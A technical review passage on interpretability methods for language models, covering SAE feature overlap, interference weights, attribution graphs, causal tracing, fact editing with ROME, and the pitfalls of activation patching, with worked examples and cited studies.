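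Overlap can be useful when the features do share a meaning. SAEs often split one concept into several similar features, and a ranking by activation may pick only some of them. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, replaced some lower-ranked features in a steering set with features that had high cosine similarity to the top-ranked ones, weighting each by its similarity. They tested four ranking methods on three tasks, such as making text less toxic, in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B. The success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points, with a median of 1.2. Cosine similarity evidently added some information about effects that the activation statistics had missed, though usually not much.

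### Training features to be nearly perpendicular

If overlap causes side effects, reducing it should make interventions more precise. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) proves a version of this claim and tests it by retraining an SAE and the model around it.

Their theorem assumes that the activation is a sum of n feature directions of length 1, and that the model reads each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. An intervention that adds δ to feature j then changes the reading of feature k by δ(dₖ · dⱼ). Ideally this would be zero for every other feature. Let μ be the average of (dₖ · dⱼ)² over all pairs of different features. Averaged over the features, the squared difference between the ideal and the actual output probabilities is at most

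½‖A‖² E‖(G − I)z‖² + ½‖A‖² δ² (n − 1) μ

where z is the vector of true feature values, G contains the dot products between all directions, I is the identity matrix, and ‖A‖ is the most that the step from features to outputs can stretch a vector. The left-hand term is the error from overlaps that exists without any intervention. The right-hand term is the extra error from the intervention, and it shrinks as the directions become more nearly perpendicular.

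The bound can't get close to zero when there are many more features than dimensions. Miller and colleagues used 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions. The Welch bound implies that (n − 1)μ is then at least 27.4, so an average feature's squared overlaps with all the others add up to far more than its own squared length of 1. This minimum corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.0205, only slightly below the 0.0208 for random directions. Training can therefore undo the clustering of related features, but it can't remove the overlap that comes from having so many of them. A real SAE limits the damage by keeping only the most active features and setting the rest to zero. It also reads features with a separate encoder, which the theorem doesn't cover.

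The researchers started from an existing SAE for the middle of Gemma-2-2B and trained it further on mathematics problems, with a penalty on the squared dot products between decoder directions. They then inserted the SAE into the model so that all information had to pass through it, froze the decoder, and used LoRA to adapt the model. They tested three penalty strengths against a baseline with no penalty.

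The researchers found 12 features for male first names and wrote each name into 30 word problems. One problem says that Mike writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week and asks how many pages he writes in a year. Whenever the feature for the original name was active, the researchers switched it off and set another name's feature to 200. This gave 3,960 cases. The model used the new name in 74.9% of them with the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. The share of correct answers did not change significantly. When the researchers replaced Mike's feature with one for aquariums, the model fitted the new feature to the context by writing about "Aquaman" and still reached the correct answer of 624 pages.

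If the model uses the new name, the intervention had its intended effect, but it could still have had side effects. Correct arithmetic is only weak evidence against them, because the answer doesn't depend on the name. Miller and colleagues therefore measured how much the mix of active SAE features changed and how much of the original wording survived. They measured the surviving wording as the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both the original and the changed answers.

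| Penalty | Share of original wording kept | Change in active features (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty did slightly better than no penalty on both measures, but the weaker ones did worse, even though they also reduced the overlaps. If overlap between decoder directions were the main source of side effects, both measures should improve steadily down the table. The evidence that the penalty makes interventions more effective is stronger than the evidence that it makes them more isolated. In Llama-3.2-1B, stronger penalties again made the model use the new name more often, and the two strongest also made the old name disappear more reliably.

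The method has several drawbacks. With the strongest penalty, the SAE used about two thirds as many features as it did with no penalty. The two training stages took 24 hours on four large GPUs for a 2-billion-parameter model. The LoRA step also changes the model, so we can't conclude from precise control over the adapted model that the original represents these concepts separately.

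## Connection weights between features

Researchers at Anthropic trained a small transformer in which the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Such connections arise because feature directions overlap, which is also why steering with one feature can partly steer with another. They make a model harder to understand from its weights, because a large connection that does nothing useful looks the same as one the model depends on.

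### Virtual weights

Suppose a feature s adds its decoder direction dₛ to the residual stream, and a feature t in a later layer detects its own pattern with an encoder vector wₜ. The virtual weight from s to t is the dot product

Vₛₜ = wₜ · dₛ

When s has activation hₛ, it adds hₛVₛₜ to the input of t through the residual stream. The weight is virtual because the model doesn't store it as a parameter. If the target is an output token, its unembedding vector replaces wₜ, so the logit lens's top tokens for a feature are the ones to which it has the largest virtual weights.

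Unlike the decoder cosine, a virtual weight gives the exact direct effect of one unit of the source's activation on the target's input, apart from normalization. Both measures are static, so neither shows how often the source is active or whether the target responds to the extra input.

Since a model with more features than dimensions can't make all their directions perpendicular, unrelated features end up with virtual weights between them. Take three features, for rain, chess and taxes, in a stream with two dimensions. The most even arrangement places their directions 120° apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the next layer detects each feature with the same direction, the virtual weights are:

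| From | To rain | To chess | To taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chess | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Taxes | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

If only rain is active, with an activation of 1, chess and taxes each receive −0.5. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes this error. But if rain and chess are both active, each receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half the correct value. The arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together.

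*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that overlap can help when features are correlated, so a weight between different features is not always an error. If rain and umbrellas usually occur together, a positive weight between their features can strengthen a correct signal.

### A toy model with known connections

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied this problem in networks whose correct connections they knew. The simplest network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and has to reconstruct them:

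x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

About 2% of the features are active in each input x. The matrix U = WᵀW contains the virtual weights from every input feature to every output feature. Without compression, the network would only need to connect each feature to itself, so most of the other weights in U are by-products of the compression.

Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a weight and the value it would ideally have without compression, so a single weight can be partly real and partly interference. Under the second, which they mainly use, a weight is interference if removing it alone lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

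The real weights were easy to recognize in this simple network. When the researchers trained a second network from a different random start, the real weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Real and interference weights are harder to tell apart in language models. Anthropic's earlier work had found a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, whose plausible and implausible connections overlapped in size.

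To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues gave a network a harder task, computing y = ReLU(Ax + v) for 128 features through a layer with only 16 dimensions. The matrix A connects features only within eight groups of 16, and only about 10% of the possible connections within a group exist, so roughly 205 of the 16,384 virtual weights correspond to real connections. The virtual weight matrix has a rank of at most 16, so it generally can't equal A. In the trained network, real and interference weights were similar in size, and no threshold on size could separate them.

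Measuring the change in loss for every weight is impractical in a large model, so the researchers tried substitutes that take less compute: the size of the weight, how often the two features are active together, and two scores that combine weight and activity. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The substitutes looked more promising when the researchers measured the share of the total benefit captured rather than the number of real weights found, because removing many of the real weights barely changes the loss. Olah and colleagues describe all these results as preliminary.

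Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, later rebuilt the harder network with one change to its training and found two ways to recover the connections in A that far outperformed all four substitutes. One averages gradients at random points between the intact and the ablated network. The other learns a score for every weight by repeatedly keeping a random number of the top-scoring weights, suppressing the rest and adjusting the scores to reduce the loss. Keeping only the weights with the highest learned scores gave a lower loss than the original network had.

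Arora and colleagues also object to removing weights one at a time, because weights can interact. For example, suppose two features are always active together and have weights of 0.5 and −0.5 to the same target. Removing either weight alone shifts the target's input and may raise the loss, so both look real, even though removing both changes nothing.

### Interference in a trained transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) built the model that connects "IN" to "utions" for *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. It has one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code, and left out normalization so that each connection through the stream would be a fixed product of matrices.

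The researchers replaced the model's MLP with a 4,096-feature transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP's output from its input. They then wrote out every virtual weight among tokens, positions, features and output tokens, including those that pass through attention or determine where the model attends. This gave about 331 million weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters. With the transcoder's error added back, the expanded model computes exactly the same outputs as the original.

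The researchers scored these weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight influences the function the model computes:

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a contains the weight's contribution to each logit, p contains the output probabilities, and E is the average over text. This is the earlier approximation of KL divergence at the output layer, applied to a single weight. For a weight w from a source with activation h to the logit of token j, it becomes

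effectiveness = ½ w² E[h² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if its target is never a plausible next token. When the source activation is 1, a weight of 4 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.000008. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08, 10,000 times as high.

A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in loss from ablating it, so harmful weights have negative values. Suppose a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token whose probability is 0.2. Ablating the weight lowers the loss by 0.135 if that token is wrong and raises it by 0.865 if the token is correct. The weight is therefore helpful if the token is correct more than 13.5% of the time.

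The example with "IN" comes from the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", a neurotransmitter whose name appears in capitals in the titles of some scientific papers. After "IN", the model has to predict "E". Of the three paths to the output, the direct path from the current token and its position gives the highest score to "Mrs", attention to "ely", and the MLP to "ATION". But "E" scores fairly high on all three, so the sum of its scores is high.

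The largest weight from "IN" goes to "utions". Since "utions" is never the correct next token there, this weight can only raise the loss. It does little damage, because the other paths make "utions" very unlikely. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moves "E" up to second place, behind "T", and the other top tokens are also plausible continuations in capitals. This connection runs directly from one token to another, so a badly trained feature dictionary can't be the cause.

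Training does little to remove such a weight, because the gradient of the loss with respect to a wrong token's logit equals that token's probability, which is almost zero here.

### Size and usefulness

The study found that helpful and harmful weights occur across the entire range of sizes. Among the weights from "IN", the median size is about a third of the largest, but the median effectiveness is about one ten-thousandth of the highest. Keeping only the largest weights would therefore retain many that do nothing or cause harm, and discard small ones that the model uses.

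A feature's largest weights are sometimes helpful. For example, one feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these help. But a feature for the ends of words in European languages, especially French, has its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list but leaves some harmful weights near the top.

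A feature for line breaks in computer code shows how large weights can mislead even when they carry a real signal. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but position affects the feature less than these weights suggest, because it also reaches the feature through attention and the two inputs almost cancel. Together they supply at most about 30% of what the feature needs to become active. The line-break token has only a weak positive weight. The strongest negative weights come from other kinds of white space and stop the feature from becoming active on them, while the feature depends on attention to detect code.

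Effectiveness better separates helpful weights from harmful ones, mainly at the extremes. Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights across the whole range of effectiveness and found that the most effective ones were overwhelmingly helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed.

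Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss on new text by only 0.01, from about 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead gave a higher loss at every percentage removed. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the total benefit of the helpful ones was about 13 times the total damage from the harmful ones.

However, removing interference did not leave a model simple enough to understand. In the same sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive average helpfulness. Even counting only the statistically clear cases, the whole model would have tens of millions of such weights. Keeping about 2.4% of the weights would lose only a tenth of the total benefit, but that is around 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. These estimates add up the effects of ablating weights one at a time, so removing many together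 could have a different result.

Turner and colleagues suspect that the choice of features is at fault, because a model can have dense connections in one set of features and sparse ones in another. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) instead trains transformers with most of their weights set to zero. This produces small circuits, but sparser models are less capable. The method also requires training a new model, so it can't explain an existing one.

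### Graphs for a single prompt

A researcher can avoid most interference by asking only what happened on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, do this with attribution graphs, which show how features contributed to a particular prediction. They replace the model's MLPs with transcoder features that can contribute to several later layers. They then add back the transcoder's errors and hold attention and normalization fixed at their values for that prompt. Each feature's input is now a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors:

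contribution of s to t = hₛ × (weight from s to t on this prompt)

This weight includes the virtual weight and any paths through the fixed attention patterns. If s is inactive, its contribution is zero, however large the weight. The researchers also leave out inactive targets. Their largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token, so nearly all possible connections are excluded. They then remove the features and connections with the least influence on the answer.

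For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two main paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general. The other runs from "Michael Jordan" to features for basketball.

Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature on the second. This is good evidence that the graphs reflect the model's computation, though the tests also held attention fixed. Ameisen and colleagues point out that an ablation is then almost certain to confirm a direct connection, so the tests mainly check longer chains of connections.

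Each of these graphs covers one prompt, so it doesn't show which connections matter on other prompts, or whether a contribution that helped on this one usually does harm. It also doesn't show why the model attended to a particular token. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question but didn't show how the model had recognized the correct option.

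Features that other features keep inactive are also missing from the graph unless a researcher adds them. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. A researcher needs to know about this suppression to explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan.

### Weighting connections by co-activation

To recover a picture that holds across prompts, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active its two features are on the same tokens. Their preferred score is called target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

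TWERA = (E[hₛhₜ] / E[hₜ]) × Vₛₜ

The fraction is the average activation of the source, with tokens counting more when the target is more active. Like the formula for the causal similarity of two SAE features, the score multiplies a geometric factor by one that depends on co-activation. Three invented connections show its effect:

| Virtual weight | Weighted average of source activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|
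| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2 |

The largest weight drops out because its features are never active together. In an 18-layer model, the researchers examined the connections of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share joined features that never occurred together in those tokens, though some might in other text. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest weights were with features that had no clear relation to games. The ranking by TWERA contained many more features that made sense.

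As the bottom row of the table shows, TWERA can rank the connection between two features highly because they are often active together, even if one hardly affects the other. Ameisen and colleagues found many tiny virtual weights with high TWERA scores, so the score does more than filter out interference. *Circuit Insights* (2025) criticizes the score for depending on the dataset that supplies the activations. A connection used mainly in legal documents would rank low in a sample of computer code.

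Despite these weaknesses, the score can help predict which features affect the output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) compares two features that were active on the word "green" and had mostly green-related top tokens in the logit lens. When researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, inhibiting the first feature changed the answer from green to red, but inhibiting the second did not. The first feature's connections with the highest TWERA scores led to features for naming colours, while the second's led to features for the numerical codes that computers use for colours. Inhibiting the second feature changed the answer only when the researchers asked for the code for green.

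They then tested ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features by how likely they were to do so. On a scale where 0 means that the correct feature always came first and 0.5 is the average for random guessing, the results were:

| Information about each feature | Average rank of the correct feature |
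|---|---|
| Text that activates it | 0.457 |
| Text and top tokens | 0.446 |
| Text and connections ranked by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The connections helped more than the logit lens did, but the ranking was still far from reliable even with all three kinds of information. The test was also small, with only ten groups.

TWERA also misses connections that successfully inhibit their target. If a feature for familiar names always switches off a feature for being unable to answer, the two are never active together and the score is zero. Turner and colleagues' effectiveness measure can detect such a connection because it recomputes the target's activation without the weight, which shows that the target would have switched on. But they don't expect this measure to scale well to the largest models, where researchers may still need approximations such as TWERA.

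## How far interventions can serve as the standard

Researchers usually trust an ablation over a cosine when the two conflict, although an ablation can also be misleading. Later layers can compensate for what it removes, which hides the feature's importance. It can also push the model into a state that real text never produces, and the output may then change for reasons that play no part in ordinary runs. An intervention does show what this model outputs after this change, but errors arise when researchers infer from that result how the unaltered model works. A flaw in the ablation doesn't show that the cosine was right, since both can be misleading about the same feature.

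### Causal tracing

The best-known dispute of this kind is about where language models store facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the hidden states that matter most when GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
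2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they corrupt the subject again but put back the clean state at one token and one layer. The later layers then run as usual.

If o is the correct answer, two differences in its probability summarize the result:

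total effect = P_clean(o) − P_corrupted(o)

indirect effect = P_restored(o) − P_corrupted(o)

The indirect effect here is everything that reaches the output through the restored state, including through that state's direct path to the unembedding. Averaged over 1,000 facts, the total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6, so Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

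They tested this by editing a fact. Their method, ROME, treats an MLP's second weight matrix W as a memory that turns an input k, which represents the subject, into an output that contains facts about it. The edit replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where C describes typical inputs to the matrix and keeps the disturbance to other memories small. The vector Λ ensures that Ŵk is a new output, optimized to make the model say "Paris", for example. On a standard set of facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

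### Editing where tracing finds nothing

If the edit works because it changes where the model stores the fact, it should work best at the layers that tracing identifies. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They applied ROME at nine layers and measured how much each edit raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the possible gain. They then correlated this rewrite score with the share of the original probability that tracing restored at the same layer. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

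| Used to predict the rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The failures at the last layer probably account for much of the 94.7%. The high scores are only part of the explanation, though, because tracing also added little when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added only about 3 points even when the task was to make the model give the correct answer despite noise added to the subject, which closely resembles tracing.

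Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing identifies which states carry a fact through a run, while editing tests where a change can best override the answer. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Many layers could store a given fact even if only a few do.

A successful edit may be weak evidence of where a model represents a trait. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested a method that makes a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by adding vectors to 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because probes could read truthfulness most easily from them. With the method's own vectors, editing these heads worked much better than editing random ones. Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, and random sets often did as well as the chosen one. Edits to five of 24 random single heads matched the effect of fine-tuning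 the whole model, although probes read truthfulness poorly from all five. The chosen heads' original advantage therefore depended on using a weak edit. However, the experiments cover one trait in one model, and a trained edit can add information that the head never carried.

Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit, with modest benefits. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared layers chosen by tracing with the last three layers of Gemma 3. Edits to the traced layers succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 94.8% for the last three, and scored 75.0 rather than 70.9 on one measure of generalization. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) instead chooses layers by gradients, citing the weak link between tracing and editing. Tracing has held up better as a description of where facts pass through a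 model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced four models and found an important site at the subject's last token in all of them. Gradients pointed to the same site, and disabling MLPs gave a similar result.

### Corruption and metric

How researchers corrupt the prompt can determine whether tracing finds a clear location. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda repeated the search for facts in GPT-2 XL, but replaced the noise with a different subject, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". The clear peak around layer 16 almost disappeared. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement, depending on how many layers they restored together. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacement gave the sharper peak.

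A second task suggests why the two methods differ. GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", using attention heads that copy the name they attend to. On normal prompts, these heads place 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" reverses the roles of the names, and the heads attend to "John" just as strongly. Adding noise to the second "John" instead splits their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. When Zhang and Nanda restored the earlier heads that direct this attention, they recovered the whole logit difference after replacement but only 49% of it after noise. The noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information.

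Measuring an intervention's effect by the probability of the correct answer can miss components that work against that answer. After replacement, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so no component could lower that average by more than 0.03. One attention head known to suppress the answer lowered it by 0.022, below the detection threshold of 0.027. The logit difference has no such floor and did detect the head.

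Tracing studies also tend to restore several adjacent MLP layers at once, because single layers have small effects. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of restoring layers together was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. A high peak may therefore reflect interactions among several layers.

### A patch that creates its own effect

Patching a whole layer can't show which direction within it matters. A narrower method copies only the component along a unit vector v from run A into run B:

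patched state = b + (v · a − v · b) v

where a and b are the two runs' states. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can produce exactly the expected output through a route that the model never uses. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)  and  output = 2h₂ + h₃

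The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would strongly affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero. Only the third carries the value of x to the output. The table shows the effect of copying parts of a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

| Copied part | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
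| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch combines two units that have no effect on the output when copied alone. The runs differ by 4 in the first unit, and the patch spreads this difference over both units. The second unit rises to 2, which adds 4 to the output. A researcher who saw only the outputs would conclude that this direction stores x just as the third unit does.

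Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it has the desired effect. They wanted to make the model choose the wrong name by changing its information about which name came first. The table gives the average percentage drop in the logit difference between the correct and wrong names. A drop of more than 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average.

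| | Direction in an MLP layer | Direction in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Patch along the direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same, without the part that the relevant later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Patch of the whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

MLPs can contain many such directions. This layer has 3,072 units but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect. The researchers used DAS to find an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They also showed that edits like ROME's are roughly equivalent to interventions along one direction. Such an edit could therefore work by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use, which may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing had not found them.

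Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, object to calling this an illusion in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Real representations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a correct direction may also have a component that those weights ignore. When they removed this component from the third unit's direction in the small network, the patch kept only 20% of its effect. The test would thus reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider correct.

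The 20% figure depends on leaving the rest of the direction shorter than 1. Rescaled to unit length, the rest is (0, 0.89, 0.45), and patching along it gives an output of 5, the full effect. The misleading direction leaves the same unit vector, so the rescaled test can't distinguish the two directions either. Wu and colleagues are right that the test fails in this network.

Wu and colleagues also criticize the experiments. Patching along the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share a task, so a component matters if patching it removes almost half of the logit difference. Wu and colleagues point out that in a parallel experiment on factual recall, each direction was trained on a single pair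 of facts, which invites overfitting.

Patching the whole MLP layer gives the strongest evidence for the illusion in GPT-2. The patch copies everything the layer normally computes about the names, but it moved the answer slightly the wrong way. The trained direction can control the answer, but the layer doesn't ordinarily pass on the order of the names.

More recent work supports the warning. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tested DAS on four models with known hidden pathways. On a gender task, 81% to 100% of the successful patches worked mainly through those pathways. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) adds that a patch can activate an unused pathway without being unusually large. In the small network, for example, the misleading patch changes the hidden units by (2, 2, 0), which is half as long as the natural difference between the runs, (4, 0, 4).

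### States outside the normal range

Many interventions create states that the model would never produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen even when every copied value comes from a natural state. Suppose a model's states fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. The paper also measures a shift away from natural states in real models for patches along average differences, SAE reconstructions and DAS.

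Whether the shift matters depends on what later layers do with it. A change that they ignore is harmless for most purposes. Grant and colleagues also construct a harmful case, in which a network chooses class A if any of its three hidden units is active. The third unit computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

and is zero for every natural state of either class. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0), a state of class B, gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the third unit rises to 0.5. The network now answers A, as a researcher would hope, but only because of a unit that is never active for real members of A.

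An unnatural state can also leave the answer unchanged in one context but change it in another. Testing every context is impossible, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the states and testing it in several contexts. They also trained DAS to keep patched states close to natural ones that should have the same meaning. In an artificial task, this reduced the shift by more than three quarters without lowering accuracy. They caution that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the shift is smaller.

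### Prompts and step size

Rewording a prompt can change the result of an intervention. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris using three wordings and got layers 16, 12 and 20. For rules, *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the effect peaked in earlier layers for formulas and descriptions than for worked instances. Further training can also move the peak. In a Qwen3 model, *Moir* (2026) found it at layer 8 before instruction tuning and at layer 14 afterwards. Naming a single layer is therefore too precise unless the result holds across wordings.

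Step size matters most for steering. The substitute code vectors worked at a length of 20 and failed at 7, so a test at one strength could have supported either conclusion. Comparing vectors at the same multiplier is also unreliable if their lengths differ. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), refusal vectors in one model had lengths from 2.8 to 5.9, but the step needed to change the model's response varied little. If the required step is 3, a vector of length 3 needs a multiplier of 1 and a vector of length 6 needs 0.5, so the longer vector looks twice as effective even though both directions work equally well.

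### Checks for each worry

No single control covers all these problems.

| Possible problem | Check |
|---|---|
| The model never produces the altered state | Copy whole states from runs on real prompts |
| Any change of this size would have the same effect | Use random directions of equal length |
| The edit would work anywhere | Train equally strong edits at random locations |
| The analysis finds a link whatever the donor | Pair results with the wrong donors |
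| The result depends on the step size | Measure the effect at many strengths and with both signs |
| Another component can replace the altered one, or must act with it | Patch in both directions between the two runs |
| A patch along one direction creates its own effect | Patch the whole component as well |
| The result depends on the wording | Test on new prompts |

Random controls matter most when researchers train the intervention, because training can find an effect in almost any location. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) therefore counts only how much a trained subspace's effect exceeds those of random subspaces and simpler patches. Testing on new prompts shows whether a trained intervention generalizes. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), DAS learned to swap the carried digit in additions using about half of the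 residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, but the swap did not work reliably on new problems. Pairing results with the wrong donors exposes errors in the statistics, as it did in the first analysis of patching between number prompts.

Measuring an intervention's effect at many strengths shows whether a conclusion depends on a plateau or a sudden jump. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) varies both the strength and the sign of a steering vector and includes a strength of zero, where any change must come from the experimental setup. But a smooth curve doesn't show that the model uses the direction in ordinary text, because an unused pathway can respond just as smoothly.

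Causal tracing copies states only from the clean run into the corrupted one, so it can miss a state that is necessary for the answer but can't produce it alone. Copying states from the corrupted run into the clean one would reveal it.

Natural donor states are the best protection against unnatural inputs, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a state from one prompt may not fit the context of another. To test what a cosine between two features implies, researchers also have to change individual directions, and they rarely have a natural state that differs only in the direction being changed.
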